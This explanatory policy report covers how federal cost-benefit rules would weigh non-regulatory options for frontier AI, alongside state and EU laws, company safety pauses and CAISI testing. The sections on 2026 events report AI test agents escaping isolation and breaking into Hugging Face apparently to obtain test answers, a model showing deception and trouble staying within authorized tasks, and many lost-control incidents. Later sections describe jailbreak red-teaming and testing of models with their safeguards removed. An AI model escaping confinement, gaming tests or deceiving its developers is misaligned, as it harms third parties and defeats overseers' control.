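# Federal alternatives to binding rules on frontier AI, and how a cost-benefit comparison would weigh them

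## What must an agency consider before it regulates?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the most capable available at the time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single model may write software, explain a chemistry paper and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Proposals to regulate frontier models mostly aim to prevent catastrophes, meaning mass deaths or economic damage on a national scale. A model could help someone with modest training make a biological or chemical weapon. It could find and exploit software flaws fast enough to shut down hospitals, banks or a power grid. Developers could also lose control of a system that pursues goals they never intended. Theft would increase all these risks, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove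 its safeguards. In each case, most of the loss would fall on people who had no dealings with the developer. Economists call such a loss an externality, and externalities are the usual argument for government action.

An agency could issue a binding rule, or mandate, which imposes a legal duty on AI developers and a penalty for non-compliance. For example, it might forbid the release of a frontier model until outside testers had examined it. But since the 1980s, presidents have directed agencies to compare such a rule with other ways of reaching the same goal, some of which developers can legally refuse.

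### Executive Order 12866

*Executive Order 12866*, which President Bill Clinton signed on September 30, 1993, remains the main order on how agencies plan rules. Agencies send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They generally cannot publish these rules until OIRA finishes its review or reaches its time limit, which is 90 days for most rules.

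Under Section 1(a), agencies should issue only regulations that a statute requires, that are needed to interpret a statute, or that a "compelling public need" makes necessary, such as a failure of private markets to protect public safety. They should weigh the available alternatives, "including the alternative of not regulating", and choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another. Under Section 1(b)(3), alternatives to direct regulation include economic incentives, such as user fees or marketable permits, and information that lets the public choose for itself.

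Section 6(a)(3)(C)(iii) is the most demanding passage. For a large rule, it requires the agency to give OIRA an analysis of the costs and benefits of feasible alternatives, including "reasonably viable nonregulatory actions", and to explain why it prefers its own rule.

A rule is large in this sense if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm the economy, a sector of it, competition or public safety. A testing mandate on five or six developers might cost them less than $100 million a year in compliance, but delays to the release of leading models could raise its total economic effect well above that amount. A smaller rule that raises novel legal or policy issues still goes to OIRA with an assessment of its costs and benefits, but the agency does not have to provide the full comparison with non-regulatory actions.

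For three decades, *Executive Order 12866* left out independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. A February 2025 amendment brought them in, so the duty now covers almost any agency that might write an AI rule. But nobody can enforce it in court, because under section 10 the order creates no rights against the government. A developer who thinks an agency ignored a good voluntary scheme would have to challenge the final rule on other legal grounds.

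### Circular A-4

The order contains no method for making the comparison. OMB supplied one in September 2003 in Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The Biden administration issued a revised version on November 9, 2023, which applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Less than a year later, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which has been in force again since then.

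The result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on which version of Circular A-4 applies. Cordes (2026), one of the 2023 draft's eight peer reviewers, revisits it in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The draft had a default discount rate of 1.7 percent, which gives distant benefits far more weight than the older 7 percent, and it gave analysts more room to count benefits abroad. Under the 2003 version, analysts focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately. If a rule prevented a pandemic caused by a misused AI model, most of the deaths averted might be counted among those foreign effects.

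An agency following the 2003 Circular starts its analysis with the need for federal action. It identifies a market failure, such as an externality or poor information, or some other compelling reason to act. It then explains why courts, states or the market would not deal with the problem well enough.

The agency then sets a baseline, the analyst's best account of what would happen without the action under study. The analyst counts only the benefits and costs that a rule would add to this baseline. If developers would have tested their models anyway, the analyst leaves those tests out of both the benefits and the costs of a testing mandate.

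Next, the agency lists alternatives. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Alternatives* reproduces the Circular's suggestions, which include different degrees of stringency, lighter requirements for small firms, later compliance dates, performance standards instead of design standards, market-oriented approaches, and information measures instead of regulation. Most of these are variants of a rule, and information measures come closest to making compliance voluntary.

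The Circular says that informational remedies are often preferable to a rule where a market fails because people lack information. Its first example is a standardized testing and rating system set up by the government, whose use can be mandatory or voluntary. This resembles the work of CAISI, the federal AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests models on a voluntary basis. But the approach only partly fits frontier AI. A crash-test score helps car buyers, whereas most victims of an AI-enabled attack would not have bought the model, so better information would protect them only if it changed what developers, insurers or officials do.

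For each serious alternative, the agency then estimates costs and benefits, in dollars where it can and in physical units or words where it cannot. Costs include government spending and any harm to productivity or competition, as well as what companies pay. The agency compares the alternatives by their incremental costs and benefits. Suppose a voluntary scheme costs $20 million and yields $100 million in benefits, while a mandate costs $120 million and yields $180 million. The voluntary scheme is better because the mandate costs $100 million more but adds only $80 million in benefits. If the agency had left out the voluntary scheme, the mandate would have looked worthwhile, with a net benefit of $60 million.

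Because costs and benefits arrive in different years, the analyst discounts them, dividing an amount *t* years away by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies normally show results at both 3 and 7 percent. A benefit of $1 billion ten years away is worth about $744 million today at 3 percent and $508 million at 7 percent. At thirty years, the figures are $412 million and $131 million. The choice of rate therefore matters a good deal for research whose benefits arrive late, but hardly at all for a test that prevents a disaster next year.

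Catastrophic risks are also difficult to assess because nobody has reliable frequencies for disasters that have not yet happened. When a benefit is hard to measure, the Circular recommends break-even analysis, which works out how large the benefit must be for an option to cover its cost. If an option costs *C* a year and the disaster would cost *L*, the option breaks even when it cuts the yearly probability of the disaster by *C*/*L*. A rule that costs $500 million a year, set against a $1 trillion disaster, needs a cut of 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. The question is then whether a cut of that size is believable. This test is fairly weak by itself, because almost any cheap measure with a plausible rationale will pass it, and another option might achieve the same cut for less money.

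### Options that a developer can decline

A non-regulatory option is a federal action that a developer can decline without breaking the law. Declining may still hurt. A company might lose a large contract or the goodwill of the White House, and the option remains non-regulatory as long as the refusal is lawful. Four such options are available for frontier AI:

- Government testing, in which federal experts examine a model with the developer's agreement.
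- Public money for safety research, in universities, companies or the government's own laboratories.
- Conditions on federal contracts and other benefits, where a developer accepts safety terms in return for sales to the government or something else it wants.
- Voluntary standards and pledges, which developers adopt or sign without any legal penalty for breaking them.

This test is stricter than section 1(b)(3), which lists user fees and marketable permits as alternatives to direct regulation. Both fail the test because a company that refuses to pay the fee, or operates without the permit, breaks the law. Mandatory disclosure also fails, although the Circular groups it with information measures.

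A safety condition in a federal contract is non-regulatory for the developer, which can turn the contract down, but it may still count as a rule for the agency. *Executive Order 12866* excludes regulations on military and foreign affairs functions from its definition of a rule, but expressly keeps procurement regulations in. An agency that wrote AI safety terms into general contracting regulations could therefore have to prepare the same analysis as for a mandate.

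The duty to compare alternatives also applies only to planned rules. An agency that wants to mandate testing must consider voluntary testing first, but it can start a voluntary testing programme without giving OIRA a comparison with a mandate. That programme can grow for years before anyone estimates its net benefits.

An agency also cannot simply pick the option that scores best. Only Congress can appropriate money, so a regulator with no research budget cannot decide to fund research instead of writing a rule, and an agency without statutory power over AI developers cannot fine them. It can still analyze options that it cannot choose. As the Mercatus Center points out, the Circular's instructions extend to alternatives outside an agency's current legal authority when those would better serve the order's principles. The findings then go to the president and Congress, who may or may not supply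 the missing money or power. An agency that faces a near-term danger has some reason to discount an option that depends on a future vote.

### The ten-for-one order

Executive Order 14192, which restored the 2003 Circular, also makes it harder for agencies to regulate. An agency that proposes or issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. It must offset the new rule's costs with savings from repeals, and since fiscal year 2026 it must also keep its total new costs within a limit that the OMB director sets.

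Jeffrey Clark, as acting head of OIRA, set out the details in March 2025 in memorandum M-25-20, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025). The memorandum applies the requirement to final actions that are significant under Executive Order 12866, and to significant guidance documents, if they impose total costs above zero. Agencies express costs as a present value in 2024 dollars at a 7 percent discount rate. In one example, ten repeals that save $200 million cover a new rule that costs $150 million, and the agency may bank the remaining $50 million. A cabinet department counts as one agency, so the Commerce Department could offset the cost of an AI rule with savings from an unrelated bureau.

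This count excludes benefits. Agencies must still weigh them under the older order when deciding whether to regulate, as Clark made clear. But a rule that costs $150 million needs the same offsets whether its benefits are $10 billion or barely enough to justify the cost.

A regulation that only moves money from taxpayers to recipients, through a grant or benefit programme, needs no offset; Clark's examples are Pell grants for students and Medicare spending. New reporting duties may need an offset, however, as may new conditions for receiving a grant, loan or permit, and rules that make federal agencies use more resources. Safety research that Congress funds, and that an agency supports without any significant rule or guidance document, would not need an offset, but a new safety condition on the same grants might. Even a voluntary AI standard could need one if OIRA reviewed it as significant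 guidance and found that it imposed costs.

The order exempts regulations on national security functions, which could cover a mandate against catastrophic AI risk, but Clark defined the exemption narrowly. The cost-benefit analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a rule with the force of law, OIRA and the agency must also agree that it qualifies for the "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip the usual public notice and comment. An agency that had spent a year taking comments on a testing mandate would struggle to argue that the mandate qualified. Agencies generally get extra time to find offsets for emergency rules. When Congress requires a rule by a deadline, the agency may issue it on time and provide the offsets as soon as practicable afterward.

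An agency head choosing between a mandate and a voluntary scheme with equal net benefits will usually have to repeal ten existing rules to adopt the mandate but none to adopt the scheme. This gives non-regulatory options an advantage inside government that is unrelated to how much risk they remove.

### How agencies treat alternatives in practice

Agencies name alternatives more often than they compare them. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University, rated the analyses for 87 major rules from 2008 and 2009 on a series of questions, each scored from 0 (no useful content) to 5. Seven analyses identified no alternative. Thirty-four, nearly 40 percent, had no content on which alternative would bring the greatest net benefits, and 38 had none on cost-effectiveness. The Department of Health and Human Services considered no alternatives to a rule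 on Medicaid premiums because Congress had required that specific regulation. The Labor Department mentioned insurance premiums and wages as incentives for crane safety, then dismissed them without citing evidence. The Mercatus Center's average score for 108 economically significant rules from 2008 to 2012 was 31.2 out of 60.

Timing may explain much of this. Jerry Ellig, an economist who worked on the scoring project, argued in Senate testimony that the analyses were often "advocacy documents" for decisions agencies had already made (Ellig 2015). Someone who writes an analysis after the decision has little reason to look hard for alternatives to the chosen rule. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) added the scores for 2013 and concluded that agencies often adopt costly regulations without knowing whether a more effective alternative exists.

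The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has generally judged agencies more favourably. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2014) covered 203 rules and found that agencies included key elements such as a discussion of alternatives, though how often and how fully varied with the type of rule. GAO's earlier *Regulatory Reform* (1998) examined 20 analyses in more depth. Agencies had used 12 of them to find the most cost-effective of several similar alternatives or to carry out a rule cost-effectively, and only one of the 20 had gone through independent peer review. An agency that compares similar ways to regulate has not necessarily asked whether a voluntary programme would be enough.

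In 2014, GAO also examined seven analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency. It found that the agency's analysis for a rule on commercial and industrial incinerators did not explain why the agency chose an alternative that lacked the greatest net benefits.

None of these samples includes an AI rule, and the newest is more than ten years old. The Mercatus scores also rest on the judgement of evaluators at an institute sceptical of regulation. But GAO has no such leaning, and its closer reviews found similar gaps.

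When the Energy Department proposed efficiency standards for water heaters and pool heaters in 2009, its analysts considered eight alternatives, an approach the Mercatus Center singled out as good practice. The alternatives were no new action, consumer rebates, consumer tax credits, manufacturer tax credits, voluntary efficiency targets, subsidies for early replacement, bulk government purchases, and changes to state building codes. Several have rough counterparts for frontier AI: the voluntary targets resemble company pledges, the bulk purchases resemble federal contracts with safety terms, and the rebates and credits are a form of public funding. The Energy Department had a large advantage over an agency considering AI rules, because engineers can measure how much gas a water heater burns.

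## What would developers do without a new federal rule?

The leading AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply. State and European laws require parts of this work, and the companies do the rest by choice. Counting this work as the baseline can sharply reduce the benefits that analysts may attribute to a new federal rule.

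Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the risk, and a precaution would prevent $1 billion of expected losses a year if all of them took it. Four already do, at a cost of $20 million a year each. A rule requiring the precaution would change only what the fifth developer does, so it would add $200 million in benefits and $20 million in costs, for a net benefit of $180 million a year. An analyst who ignored the baseline would count the full $1 billion in benefits and all five developers' costs, $100 million, and report a net benefit of $900 million.

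Costs do not always fall in proportion to benefits. If the last 20 percent of the risk came from ten small companies, each facing a cost of $15 million, the rule would still produce $200 million in benefits but would cost $150 million. It might also create paperwork for the four companies that already comply.

A voluntary precaution may also work less well than a mandatory one. Let *B* be the total benefit, *s* the coverage (the share of total risk that comes from developers who already take the precaution), and *q* the effectiveness of their version compared with the required one. The rule then adds *B*(1 − *sq*). With *s* at 80 percent and *q* at 75 percent, it adds $400 million, twice the earlier figure, but the analyst must also count what the four companies would spend to improve their precautions.

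Under the 2003 Circular, analysts setting a baseline also consider how the market may change, what other governments may require, and how well companies will comply.

### State laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards, protect unreleased model weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

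Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The company decides how strict its framework is and can later loosen it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The state has also created a scheme for credentialed auditors, but developers don't have to use them. Stricter duties may follow, because in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and emergency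 shutdown.

California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already had frameworks, but found their reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. SB 53 therefore added disclosure and a penalty to largely existing practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

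New York's RAISE Act will not bind anyone until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The framework duties in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) match California's almost word for word. Other parts are tougher:

- Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours.
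- Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

New York is still hiring staff to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on November 10, and a week later the state attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). All three states rely on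 transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

These laws may not last. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's, among others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was still contesting federal preemption in late November 2026, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress can override state law, however. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

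If a federal rule displaced the state laws, the benefits of those laws would have to be subtracted from its own. If the state laws prevented $60 million of expected losses a year and the federal rule prevented $100 million, the gain would be $40 million. Even without preemption, a federal duty to report incidents might add little, because SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, or even a federal guidance document, in place of compliance with the state's rule.

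### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

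Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $40 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, far more than California's limit of $1 million per violation. But the Commission's capacity to check models is modest, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

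How much of the European duty's effect belongs in an American baseline depends on how companies comply. If a developer builds the same safeguards into its model everywhere, Americans already benefit and a matching US rule would add little. The US rule would still provide most of its benefits if the developer added the safeguards only for European users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

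Both companies also slowed their work without a legal order. On August 18, about a month after its agents had broken into another company's servers, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access.

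Some changes outlasted the pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now runs frontier training with no live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

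Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, without an incident prompting it to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In a December 2026 response to Amodei, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled a median postponement of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors remain free to train. The estimate covers only timing, though, and six weeks of security work could still make the next model harder to steal.

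An analyst should give lasting changes more weight than pauses. If OpenAI keeps its training runs off the internet, a rule requiring that would change little at OpenAI. A pause that ended on October 1 will not reduce risk in 2027, and nobody can be sure that another company would pause after a similar incident.

The baseline also depends on why the companies were cautious. California's attorney general announced an investigation into OpenAI in September, and both companies could see that new regulation was possible. If some of their caution was a response to that pressure, it could fade once an agency decided not to regulate. The analyst would then overstate baseline caution by assuming that 2026 behavior continues.

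### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

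Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and concluded that they were trying to get answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the agents' behavior in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

The damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe, and one intrusion is not enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is in a given year. But existing constraints had not kept a large group of agents at a leading developer inside their test environment, more than six months after SB 53 took effect. The EU's duties also applied by then, although the Commission could not enforce them until August 2.

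Existing laws also did not guarantee that governments would hear about the intrusion. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but lawyers could argue over whether the July agents fit. *EU AI Regulation Enters "Substantive Enforcement" Phase* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that the European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post.

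The public record may leave out many smaller failures. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, an analyst relying on published reports would have seen about a third of them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This suggests that the remaining risk extends beyond one developer.

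The lawsuit belongs in the baseline too. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought it under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of all kinds. He is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from those practices, and a payment of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. If the court orders those changes, OpenAI will have to take some precautions whether or not a federal agency acts.

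### Why the analyst may need two baselines

Several federal programmes also shape what developers do now. CAISI tests models by agreement, the EO 14409 framework lets developers voluntarily give the government access to frontier models before release, and company leaders signed the September 2026 accord. A president can end such programmes, and companies can leave them, as some have abandoned earlier pledges. The 2003 Circular advises analysts to consider alternative baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the results. Here, analysts could use one baseline in which today's voluntary programmes continue and another in which they lapse.

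The choice can reverse the result. Take again the voluntary scheme that costs $20 million and yields $100 million, and the mandate that costs $120 million and yields $180 million. If the mandate replaces the scheme, its results are:

| | Scheme would have continued | Scheme would have lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra benefit of the mandate | $80 million | $180 million |
| Extra cost of the mandate | $100 million | $120 million |
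| Net benefit | −$20 million | $60 million |

If *p* is the probability that the scheme lapses, the mandate's expected net benefit in millions of dollars is 60*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 80*p* − 20. The mandate breaks even at a 25 percent chance of lapse. This assumes that the government cannot revive the scheme. If it can, reviving it would bring a net benefit of $80 million, compared with $60 million for the mandate.

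If the federal programmes lapsed, developers would still have their state and EU duties unless someone repealed or overrode them, and OpenAI might well keep its new limits on internet access. The analyst should therefore remove only the precautions that depend on the federal programmes.

The second baseline is also needed to judge the voluntary programmes. If the baseline already includes CAISI's testing, continuing that testing changes nothing, so its measured benefits and costs are both zero. To judge whether the testing is worth its budget, the analyst has to compare both the testing and the mandate with a world without the testing.

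## How does federal testing work without the power to compel?

CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a second voluntary scheme, the EO 14409 framework, for models with advanced hacking abilities. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which already had a testing agreement with CAISI. The company then took its two newest models offline.

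### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies.

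Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025, but kept the institute. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The center would stay inside NIST and be the industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Some expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it continued to test models and published an evaluation of one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

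By November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the documents discussed below still use the name CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists several jobs the center has besides testing American models. It helps companies develop voluntary standards, compares American AI with foreign systems, and looks for backdoors in systems built by adversaries. It also represents the United States against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. That last job could conflict with the testing, because a published finding that an American model is dangerous might strengthen a foreign regulator's case for restricting it.

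### What developers give CAISI

The first agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

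On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record what each side intends to do but give neither side a way to enforce it.

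The five companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which lead the American field. Meta and Nvidia, which also develop frontier models, were not part of the May announcement. Chinese developers have no such agreements either, but CAISI can test a Chinese model if its weights are public. It did so with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Anyone could already download the model by then, so the test came too late to affect its release.

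Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to help design a weapon, that does not show whether it knows how. Testing the modified version shows what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards or stealing its weights. Evaluators can also test the safeguards by trying to trick the ordinary version into giving forbidden help.

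Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a test of this second kind. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected narrower methods to work in particular cases, as they do on every company's models.

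CAISI concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not list loss of control over a model, although its research blog has discussed models that cheat on tests. Experts from other agencies can join an evaluation, and many give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks.

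After a test, CAISI can share its findings with the developer. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", which the developer can decline to make.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many took place before release or how many led a developer to change a model. The figure shows that companies grant access, but it gives an analyst little basis for estimating benefits.

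### Executive Order 14409

The second scheme grew out of concern about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional cybersecurity abilities. The announcement prompted work on an executive order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then cancelled it overnight after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft. The order Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical to that draft, but it cut the government's time with a model from up to 90 days to up to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Industry representatives had argued that the longer window would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order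 on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Section 3 sets out the scheme. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives it four parts:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.
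2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim of their early access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

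The order sets a maximum window of thirty days but no minimum. The window comes before release to the trusted partners, so a public launch could be later still. A power company that received a model two weeks before the public, for example, could use the time to find and fix flaws that attackers might otherwise find with the same model.

Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. Just Security argues that the order could not have created one anyway, because Trump would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

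The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the scheme, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about models in federal systems also makes those systems more attractive to spies and criminals.

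The NSA's leading role has also drawn criticism. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and nobody outside government can comment on the criteria as they could on a proposed rule. The order does let officials share assessments with developers where appropriate. But the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the Defense Department and do not rely on AI companies for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, but the process would take longer.

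There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker might learn from them. It is much harder to justify secrecy about who takes part, what access they give and how the government handles their information.

### The unpublished framework

Trump gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also withheld the framework itself, although it was unclassified.

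OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. The next day, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to discuss it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that it was unclear whether the text was final. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used the word "baffling", objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

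The framework was unpublished as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The secrecy makes cost-benefit analysis difficult in practice. To estimate the scheme's coverage, an analyst needs to know which developers have joined and which of their models qualify. To estimate its cost, the analyst needs to know how long reviews take and how much they delay releases. Government officials may have this information, but outsiders cannot check it.

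### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8. That implies roughly $80 million for the British institute, although Britain's AI industry is much smaller. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

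By the break-even method, a $10 million budget would pay for itself if the tests cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, not counting what developers spend on the tests. That is a small reduction, but the calculation doesn't show whether such a small office can keep up with five or more developers that release models every few months.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

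Sometime in the summer, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The halt removes one of the few ways voluntary testing can pressure a developer, because customers, insurers and state officials cannot react to results they can't see.

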